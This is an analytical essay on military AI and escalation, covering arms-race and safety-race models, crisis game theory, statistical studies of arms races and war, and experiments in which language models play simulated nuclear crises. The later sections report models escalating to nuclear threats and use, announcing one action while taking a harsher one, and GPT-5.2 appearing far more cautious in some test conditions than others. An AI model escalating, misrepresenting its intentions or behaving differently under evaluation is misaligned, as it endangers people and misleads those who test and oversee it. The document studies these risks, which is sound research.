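Autonomy is unusually easy to hide. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical from outside, and that an owner who allowed an inspection could change the software back within minutes afterwards. If cheating is never detected, δⁿ shrinks to zero and a state will cheat however patient it is. Altmann and Sauer suggest keeping secure records of the data exchanged between weapons and operators,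 which investigators could examine after a suspicious attack. Such records might speed up the detection of illegal use, but they would do little to reveal stockpiled weapons that had not yet been used.

Restraint is possible only if the inequality holds, and even then mutual arming remains an equilibrium. The inequality also assumes that nobody makes a false accusation. Restraint needs no court or police force, however, because each state punishes the other's violations by arming again. A shared inspectorate would help by reducing n, and so would good satellites and spies, at least for weapons they can see.

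Jervis adds that rivals can break one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single act of cheating gains little. He thinks the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the harm a state suffers if it holds back and its rival does not. The inequality omits this payoff because it starts from two states that are already cooperating. A state that doubts whether its rival ever began to cooperate has to consider whether it could survive misplaced trust. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not.

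Governments might not even consider the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author recommended building. He compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

### Offence, defence and telling them apart

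Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. These two variables combine into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Precautions look like threats, and waiting is dangerous | Precautions still cause alarm, but both states can be safe at once |
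| Offensive and defensive weapons look different | A build-up for attack gives warning, but even a peaceful state may want offensive weapons | Each state can protect itself without threatening the other |

Whether drones favour the attacker or the defender changes from year to year. Cheap interceptors gave Ukraine a cost advantage against Shaheds that it lacked when it relied on Patriots, but faster Russian drones may remove that advantage. A government that has to plan ten years ahead cannot be confident that defence will still be cheap.

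Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones is a more lasting problem. A short-range interceptor built to chase other drones is fairly reassuring to a neighbour, but software that recognises vehicles could serve an invasion as well as a defence. Altmann and Sauer note that even some established defensive systems automatically target the source of incoming fire, which blurs the distinction.

In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) uses historical cases and a formal model of two states without a common authority to argue that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. The usual view that an advantage for attackers makes matters worse remains a reasonable starting point, but a finding that AI favours attack would not be enough to predict more war.

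### The safety race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the model closest to the rule-weakening loop, in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity (e) measures how much each team minds losing. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

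When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. If μ is less than en, the gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). Otherwise, every team chooses full safety.

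When the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting (μ) and the enmity between teams (e) are both set to 1 in the model, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the risk. Raising μ also reduces the risk, because cutting corners then matters less.

If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut safety. More information helps in the detection result but not here because the rivals learn different things. Inspectors make restraint easier when they confirm that a state tests its weapons properly, but they could speed up the race if they also reveal how close it is to a breakthrough.

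In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, described a similar pressure in remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote. He said that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events move too fast for humans to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he said it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines", and would then have to decide how to compete. The United States had not yet loosened any rule, but Work was describing the expectation that starts the rule-weakening loop.

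The model fits military AI poorly in one respect, because no side wins for good. An army that fields a system a year late can still compete, so it has less reason to take risks than a team that gets a single chance. Armed forces also suffer from their own shortcuts. According to Altmann and Sauer, militaries have a reason to keep people involved in the decision because autonomous weapons might attack their own side faster than anyone can intervene.

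### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In a crisis, either side may attack because it thinks the other is about to. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), examined whether such fears can reinforce each other when both players are rational. He gives the example of a householder and a burglar who meet, both with guns. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other will, and may then fear that the other will shoot out of the same fear.

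Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) models the case by assigning each side a payoff of 1 for peace, h for striking first, −h for being struck and 0 for a simultaneous attack. Each side also has a probability P, known to both, of attacking when it should not, whether from irrationality, misjudgement or a mistake that sends off its forces. The expected payoff is (1 − P)h for striking and (1 − P) − Ph for waiting, so waiting is better as long as P < 1 − h.

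When h = 0.5, both sides wait if the chance of an unprovoked attack by either side is 20%. If the chance is 80% for even one side, both attack. Schelling expected the two sides' fears to build on each other, but found that they did not. Calculating players compare the original risk with the threshold, and the likelihood of attack either stays the same or becomes certain.

Military AI could affect both sides of that comparison. Drone swarms that can destroy an enemy's forces before they move would raise h, and software that misreads a radar track would raise P. At h = 0.9 the highest tolerable P is 0.1, so the 20% risk that was harmless before leads to war. A crisis between heavily automated forces could therefore look calm until a small change in either number pushed it over the threshold.

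Schelling did find a version in which fear multiplies, but in it the players react nervously instead of choosing between strategies. The burglar's nerves make him more likely to shoot, which frightens the householder, whose fright makes the burglar even more nervous. A pair of differential equations describes the process, as in Richardson's model. Frightened leaders may behave this way, and so may weapons programmed to raise their readiness whenever the other side does.

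A state can sometimes reduce the danger on its own. Schelling compares the rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can do business only when both feel safe. Similarly, a state may gain by improving its enemy's warning system or by visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise.

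Governments also deliberately create a risk of war that they do not completely control, to make the other side back down. Schelling calls this brinkmanship. He imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that might start a war on any day until the rival gives in. The more automatic the box, he suggests, the less reason the rival has to test its owner's resolve, so automation could in principle shorten a crisis. But the rival must know about the box and be able to end the danger by giving in, and a secret program that reacts to radar signals meets neither requirement.

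### Automated forces and the flash crash

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist who both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, apply these worries to autonomous weapons. In their scenario, two rivals in a severe crisis have deployed swarms close to each other. The software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waits may be destroyed. The software could misclassify sunlight as a rocket flame, or react to a sudden movement or a malfunction. The other swarm then responds, and the crisis becomes a war without anyone having decided to start one.

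They contrast this with the false nuclear alarms of the Cold War, when sunlight on clouds and an accidentally loaded training tape each looked like an attack. People checked again and found the mistakes. They had time to check because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Altmann and Sauer observe that the rivals also could not rehearse an encounter between swarms. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, adds the danger of spoofing, in which someone deliberately feeds a system false signals.

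As evidence that such interactions happen, Altmann and Sauer cite a 2011 case in which two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. Simple rules can cause such a rise. If one program charges 99% of its competitor's price and the other charges 120%, each round multiplies both prices by about 1.19. As in Richardson's runaway case, the growth has no limit because the product of the two reactions is greater than one.

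A larger example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices on the New York Stock Exchange collapsed and high-speed computer trading played an essential role. The comparison supports the claim that programs can cause serious harm by reacting to each other even when none of their owners wants that result, but it does not show how often military systems would do the same. Trading programs interact constantly and can act again within milliseconds. Drones have to fly to their targets, and they run out of fuel and ammunition, so a physical exchange would have more pauses than electronic trading or an exchange of cyber attacks.

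Markets also differ from military crises in having an authority that can stop the process. In Altmann and Sauer's account, "circuit breakers" set up by the monitoring authorities suspended trading and prevented a further collapse. They acknowledge that this works because an authority above the traders enforces shared rules, and that no such authority exists between states. An exchange can also cancel trades afterwards, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. Both differences make the military case more dangerous than the market one.

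Still, an army can build a safeguard into its own software, for instance by requiring an officer's approval before a swarm fires across a border. If one side's weapons hold fire after a false alarm, the chain of reactions stops there. But the swarm may be lost if the alarm is real, so a commander will accept the safeguard more readily if other forces would survive. Altmann and Sauer accept that escalation is not inevitable, and that their mechanism does not apply when only one side has autonomous weapons. They wrote in 2017, before such weapons were operational, and their scenario remains hypothetical.

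### When the loops keep going

In all of these models, escalation feeds on itself only under certain conditions, and in most of them a single state can weaken this feedback without an agreement.

| Process | Condition for it to run | What one state could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Arming loop | Combined reactions outweigh combined fatigue (kl > ab) | React less and accept a smaller arsenal |
| Cheating on limits | The gain before detection outweighs the later loss (δⁿ below the threshold) | Improve its own intelligence, which may not reach a rival's software |
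| Rule-weakening loop | Losing seems almost as bad as an accident, and cutting safety buys a real lead | Keep its own standards and risk falling behind |
| Crisis loop | The risk of an unprovoked attack exceeds 1 − h, or leaders or machines react more strongly at each turn | Protect its forces, limit its capacity for surprise and build delays into its software |

The word "only" therefore makes the fifth step of the argument too strong as a general claim. The case for a shared institution is strongest where states must check software, because a government cannot do this by watching from outside.

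The models also do not link arms races to crises. Schelling's threshold does not include the number of weapons, so doubling both arsenals matters only if it changes the reward for striking first or the chance of a mistaken attack. Altmann and Sauer give Cold War examples of a link in each direction. The arms race produced missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which increased the fear of a first strike. Fear of a first strike also encouraged the superpowers to build nuclear submarines. But submarines are hard to find and destroy, so building them gave both sides less reason to strike first.

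## Statistical studies of arms races and war

Since the late 1970s political scientists have searched historical records for a link between arms races and war, which Richardson's equations leave out. They usually study militarised disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force against each other, and compare how often these disputes became wars when both sides had been racing to arm and when they had not.

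### Wallace's index and two recounts

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending, so that a single unusual budget would not distort the result, and calculated how fast spending was growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two powers' growth rates. A high product was supposed to mean that both powers' spending had grown quickly at the same time.

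| | Arms race before the dispute | No arms race |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23 | 3 |
| No war | 5 | 68 |
| Share that became wars | 82% | 4% |

Wallace concluded that arms races are at least an early warning of escalation and may well play a central role in it. An early warning helps diplomats decide which disputes to worry about, but it gives governments no reason to limit weapons unless the weapons also help to cause war.

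Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both the index and the list of disputes. Because the index multiplies the two sides' growth rates, it can count a one-sided build-up as a race, since 25% growth on one side and 4% on the other gives the same product as 10% on each. Wallace had also split the world wars into pairs of states, so a war between two allied powers and three others can become six cases, although the six are hardly independent of each other. He counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945 as a separate case, although the Second World War had been going on for years. He had not published his index values, and Diehl could not reproduce them.

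Diehl counted the major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 again, using a list from the Correlates of War Project, an academic database on wars. This gave 13 arms races instead of 28, and 12 wars instead of 26. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by testing different measures of an arms race on different lists of disputes. The last row below comes from one of her tests, which applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes.

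| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, wars | Other disputes | Of these, wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 13 | 3 (23%) | 73 | 9 (12%) |
| Sample | 53 | 14 (26%) | 204 | 17 (8%) |

Diehl's sample is too small to settle much. If arms races made no difference, about 1.8 of his 13 disputes involving arms races should have become wars, and he found 3. If he had found only one, racing would have looked safer than not racing. His result therefore undermined Wallace's claim but did not support the opposite claim that arming keeps the peace.

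Sample found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and war whichever measure or list she used, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars changed little. In the test shown here, a gap as wide as hers would occur about once in 3,000 tries if arms races and wars were unrelated. Her larger sample only partly explains why her result is significant and Diehl's is not, because tripling every number in Diehl's count would still leave his gap short of the usual threshold for significance.

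Sample found a much weaker link between arms races and war than Wallace did. In Sample's test, disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely to become wars as other disputes, compared with nearly twenty times in Wallace's. Almost three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race ended without war, and 17 of the 31 wars came without a race. Richardson had also found that historians mentioned an arms race in only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Sample's later work suggests that nuclear weapons may reduce the danger, which matters for any comparison with the United States, Russia and China today.

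### Arming because war looks likely

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, answered Sample by asking whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. A spurious link would arise if, for example, a quarrel over territory led two states to arm and to fight. Governments also often prepare for a war they see coming, and this selection problem could produce Wallace's lopsided table even if arms races had no effect.

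Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 disputes, the stakes are so high that 90% end in war, whether or not the states have armed. None of the other 700 do. Governments can usually tell the difference, so they enter arms races before 90% of the dangerous disputes and only 5% of the mild ones.

| | After an arms race | No arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous disputes | 270, with 243 wars (90%) | 30, with 27 wars (90%) |
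| Mild disputes | 35, with no wars | 665, with no wars |
| All disputes | 305, with 243 wars (80%) | 695, with 27 wars (4%) |

The bottom row is almost identical to Wallace's result, even though racing has no effect in this example. A researcher who knew which disputes were dangerous would compare equally dangerous disputes and see that racing made no difference. In practice, researchers lack much of that information because it was known mainly to ministers and generals.

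These assumptions are extreme, but far less extreme ones can also produce Sample's gap. Suppose 30% of the dangerous disputes and 4% of the mild ones end in war, and races precede 60% of the dangerous disputes and 4% of the mild ones. Then war follows 26% of the disputes preceded by races and 8% of the others, the same rates Sample found. This doesn't show that races are harmless, because a real effect could produce the same rates.

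Sceptics of the loop who use the selection problem to explain the statistics assume that governments arm when they expect a fight. They therefore accept much of the claim that the danger of war leads to arming, even though they reject the claim that arming leads to war.

### Rivals that never reached a dispute

Studying only disputes creates another bias, because an arms race that deters two states from any confrontation never enters the data. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. The racing pairs have 10 disputes, of which 3 become wars, while the others have 40 disputes, of which 6 become wars. Among disputes, racing seems to double the risk of war, from 15% to 30%, even though the racing pairs fought half as many wars.

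To avoid this problem, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races without considering whether a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, pairs of states that see each other as threatening competitors, between 1816 and 1993. Their measure was also meant to capture states arming in response to each other rather than two budgets that happened to rise together. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if arms races deterred confrontation.

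Gibler and colleagues also considered whether hostility between two states might explain both the arms race and the war. They used a selection model, which separates how rivals get into a dispute from how a dispute becomes a war. Arms races were still associated with both disputes and wars. This is the best historical evidence for the link between arming and war, partly because it compares hostile pairs of states with other hostile pairs. But hostility rises and falls within a rivalry, and no model can fully correct for a government's private expectation that war will come next year. The result is strong evidence against the claim that arms races generally deter, but weaker evidence that they cause wars.

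### Military spending since the Second World War

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Military Spending and War*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They use data on military spending and armed conflict for 161 countries over 75 years. In the raw data, a 12% increase in spending is associated with a 1.9% rise in the likelihood of conflict, relative to the average. When they compare each country with itself over time and remove worldwide trends, the figure falls to 0.18%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the raw association therefore came from lasting differences between countries and from worldwide trends.

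Ten years after a 12% increase in military spending, conflict was about 2% less likely than average. Benmelech and Monteiro argue that the true effect is, if anything, a larger reduction in conflict, because governments that expect war spend more, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is.

However, the study does not refute Gibler and colleagues. Most of its conflicts are civil wars. Countries were involved in conflict within a state in 24% of the yearly observations and in conflict between states in only 3%. The long-run decline comes from civil conflict, and the same method finds no discernible effect on wars between states. A separate analysis of pairs of countries, which includes only 61 conflicts, finds no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. When it also counts cases in which one country backs the other's enemies, an 11% rise in the pair's combined spending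 is associated with a 5.3% lower chance of conflict ten years later. This does not test the effect of arms races, because combined spending can rise by the same amount whether both countries arm or only one does.

The estimated effect of spending on conflict also depends on the period studied. It is positive if the data stop at any point before 1997, and it declines gradually from the 1970s. Benmelech and Monteiro suggest several reasons for the decline, including the shift towards civil war and the higher cost of interstate war in an integrated world economy. If integration was the cause, the older pattern could return as the United States and China restrict trade with each other.

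They also find that a 12% increase in military spending goes with a 3.6% fall in the long-run likelihood of conflict in democracies, but a 0.84% rise in autocracies. They attribute the difference to intent, since democracies are less likely to start wars of aggression. That fits Herz's distinction between states that arm out of fear and states that arm to expand, although regime type is a crude guide to a particular government's aims. Higher spending also makes wars deadlier, with annual battle deaths rising by 1.8% when the participants in a conflict together spend 12% more. Arming could therefore make wars worse without making them more frequent, and the fourth step of the argument about military AI requires only one of these effects.

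### Armed drones

Quantitative research on drones has produced more findings about who acquires them than about how often their owners fight afterwards. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation*, followed the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Security threats such as terrorism only partly explained that spread. The type of government made no significant difference until 2010, after which non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. Both findings complicate comparisons between states with and without drones. A government that buys drones because an insurgency is growing would probably have fought more even without them, and autocracies may differ from democracies in how readily they use force.

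Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) report in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* that between 2018 and 2023 the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40, and the number of non-state groups that had launched a drone attack in the year rose from 6 to 91. They argue that cheap drones make rebellion easier, let foreign governments intervene without risking their own soldiers, and prolong wars by making it hard to advance unseen. They also give counterexamples, such as Azerbaijan's rapid gains against Armenian forces that had too little protection from drones. Their case is plausible but rests on examples. The counts measure how widely fighters use drones rather than how many wars drones cause, since a rebel group that swaps mortars for drones adds to the total without starting a war.

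The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg sees less danger in confrontations between states. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says that many people expected drones to be a "slippery slope" to escalation, but that in many cases this escalation has not happened. Countries often respond less forcefully to drone operations, or to the loss of a drone, than they do when piloted aircraft are involved. Drones have nevertheless made military action more common. If they doubled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each one led to war, the number of wars would stay the same. Statistics on both the number of incidents and the chance of war from each are needed to tell whether drones lead to more wars or fewer.

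Those statistics will take a long time to collect because wars between states are rare. Suppose drones raised a state's chance of being in an interstate conflict from 3% a year, the average in Benmelech and Monteiro's data, to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 5,300 yearly observations of states with drones and another 5,300 of states without them. With forty drone-using states, collecting that many would take more than 130 years. Detecting even a doubling of the risk, to 6%, would take about 19 years. These figures are too low because they assume that each year is independent, while conflicts tend to last for several years. A study that finds no effect from a decade of drone use would therefore be weak evidence against the possibility that drones make war somewhat more likely.

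### Applying the record to AI and robots

Most of the historical studies measure arms races by military spending, which is a poor measure of races in cheap robots and a worse one for software. At $400 each, ten million FPV drones cost $4 billion, or 0.4% of an American defence budget of about $1 trillion. Two countries could race to build them with little change in their total spending. Total spending also would not reveal a race to add targeting software to existing drones, which could happen between one annual budget and the next.

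Deciding what counts as a race is also harder. Samuel Huntington, quoted in Nioutsikos's research on arms races and military build-ups, defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments". By that definition, the best-documented growth in military robots, in Russia and Ukraine, is not an arms race, because the two countries are already at war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that "AI arms race" may be the wrong label in any case. It also describes the balance between attack and defence as unsettled, since cheap drones and dense surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed armoured assaults in Ukraine. If AI mainly strengthens defenders, even sound findings about battleships and bombers could mislead when applied to AI.

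The record makes the arming loop a reasonable worry. War has followed more often when rivals armed against each other than when they did not, and the studies give little reason to expect an arms race to bring peace. They offer almost no evidence on fragmented governance, because none of the comparisons above separates rivals who shared a binding, verified limit on their weapons from rivals who did not. They therefore cannot show whether an institution would have prevented the wars. Few such limits have existed, and the governments that accepted them may have been the least likely to fight anyway.

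## Experiments with language models and people in simulated crises

Historical statistics don't show whether weapons make crises worse, because governments that expect a fight arm beforehand. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving many teams the same invented crisis and randomly varying one feature between them. If teams with an accurate AI weapon behave differently from teams with an unreliable one, the weapon's accuracy is the likely reason. The drawback is that nobody in an invented crisis can die or be overthrown. These experiments mostly test the crisis loop, since a game lasts hours and an arms race lasts years.

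### Early games with language models

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to reply to prompts. Armed forces are interested in using such models to support decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of a single model control eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, each nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran the simulation with five models and three opening situations: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start.

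All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the game began with a neutral scenario. They also tended to build up their forces against each other in a small-scale arms race, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. No people played the game, so the experiment does not test whether human leaders would have done better.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The study divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, each of which advised an American president. Three OpenAI models then simulated similar teams in the same crisis. Depending on the model, they chose between 9 and 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and the oldest model, GPT-3.5, came closest. All three were more likely than the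 experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two newer models were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets.

The models simulated particular people poorly. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the instructions, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation.

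### Payne's nuclear crisis games

A more elaborate set of games followed in February 2026, in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

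In each turn, a model went through the following steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do (its signal) and chose what it would actually do (its action), which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 actions. Payne had scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

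Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. At 10% per choice, a game with 20 nuclear-level choices has an 88% chance of at least one accident, and 86% of the games had at least one.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level, including levels reached by accident.

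| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model to choose strategic war, which it did once. GPT-5.2 reached strategic war twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one case and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other.

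At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports this as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which sounds like a share of decisions, but that share was at most 11%. The models made 658 choices, two per turn. One of Payne's appendices counts 28 choices at or above the tactical level before a game's final turn. Even if all 42 final-turn choices were also that high, the total would be 70. Some of those choices were threats to destroy cities, which Payne ranked above tactical strikes although they involve no explosion. The models did turn to nuclear threats often, with at least 268 choices, or 41%, at the level of nuclear signalling or higher.

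### Deadlines, threats and concessions

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the models knew that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win. Only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much between the two kinds of game, although Payne presents the difference as one of the main findings.

| | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
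|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suggests that its usual restraint came from training that rewards answers people rate as harmless, and that certain defeat overcame this restraint. Outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training. Whatever the cause, an armed force that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

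The deadlines may not have caused all of the change, since Payne did not run the same crisis with and without one. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts of power, while the games with deadlines included a fight for the regime's survival and a crisis in which the enemy seemed about to launch its missiles. Payne acknowledges that higher stakes could have produced some of the change.

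Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action the models chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times. In a real crisis that would be a considerable step back, so the models were less relentless than the absence of concessions suggests.

Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated in the next turn 25% of the time. After an action at the tactical level or above, it did so 18% of the time according to Payne's main text and 14% according to an appendix with a smaller count. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The published figures for explicit conditional threats don't quite establish this, because the 73% that failed include cases in which the opponent carried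 on as before. Those cases do not sustain a crisis loop, which requires each move to provoke a stronger one.

The games do illustrate how misjudgement can feed escalation. At the lower levels, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle range, from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adapt. Claude also misjudged an opponent. Close to victory with one turn left in a 12-turn game, it took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weak resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won.

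### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to prevent that spread. By changing which state had to decide and adding sentences to some scenarios, the researchers produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 responses.

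In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

The models chose one of the two nuclear options in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their responses. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its responses.

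A player choosing at random would pick a nuclear option 40% of the time in this benchmark and a third of the time in Payne's games, where 10 of the 30 actions were nuclear. The models chose nuclear options much less often than chance in the benchmark and somewhat more often than chance in the games. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap.

Part of the gap between the two sets of headline figures comes from counting games in one case and answers in the other. Suppose a model recommends nuclear use in 2% of its decisions, each independent of the others. Over 20 decisions, the chance that it does so at least once is 33%. If both sides use this model and each makes 20 decisions, the chance that at least one side receives such a recommendation is 55%. A low rate per answer can therefore be dangerous in a long crisis. Real decisions are not independent,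 so these percentages are only a rough guide.

The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who consulted the model once would not know that a second try might have produced the opposite advice. Consistency did not guarantee caution, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

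The answers also depended on which state the model was advising. The average rate of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some openly threaten early use. They have no answers from human experts to the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether a rate of 8% or 23% is too high.

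### How a game's design could produce escalation

The rules of Payne's games rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A model that proposed a ceasefire while its opponent attacked would automatically lose territory. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Schelling's model of surprise attack rewards both players if they keep the peace, but Payne's games gave no reward for peace itself, so the models' refusal to make concessions may have been a sensible response to the rules.

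The prompts also pushed the models toward escalation. In the alliance crisis, Payne told the models that backing down would lead allies to defect. In the crisis about a feared first strike, he told them that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and Gemini deliberately started a strategic war. GPT-5.2 started two by accident, one in the same crisis and one in the crisis about regime survival, where the prompt included a reminder that "all options must be considered". The accident rate in Payne's simulation is also high, with forces going beyond their orders in one of every ten moves. If real nuclear forces had done so that often, the Cold War would probably have ended in disaster.

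Single sentences in a scenario have a limited effect. Jensen and colleagues added text to their escalation scenarios saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The rate of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The language a model reasons in may have a larger effect. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

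A fixed menu can also leave out what a model would otherwise recommend. In a small check, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to the list, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Most of their alternatives combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. At least one of two experts judged 28 of the 40 alternatives across all four subjects to be closest to the model's usual answer. The menu therefore distorted the results somewhat but did not cause them.

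Design does not fully explain the results of Payne's games either, because different models behaved very differently under the same rules. In the alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same crisis, the game escalated to an attack on a homeland military base, and when Claude played Gemini, it escalated to threats against cities. These are single games, and Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. But the large contrast suggests that the choice of model matters as well as the rules.

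*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple, non-technical interventions in the design of an earlier wargame and found that they substantially reduced escalation. A government could do the same with its own software without its rival's agreement, so this is another way to weaken a crisis loop without a shared institution. However, the rival might not know about the change or believe it had been made.

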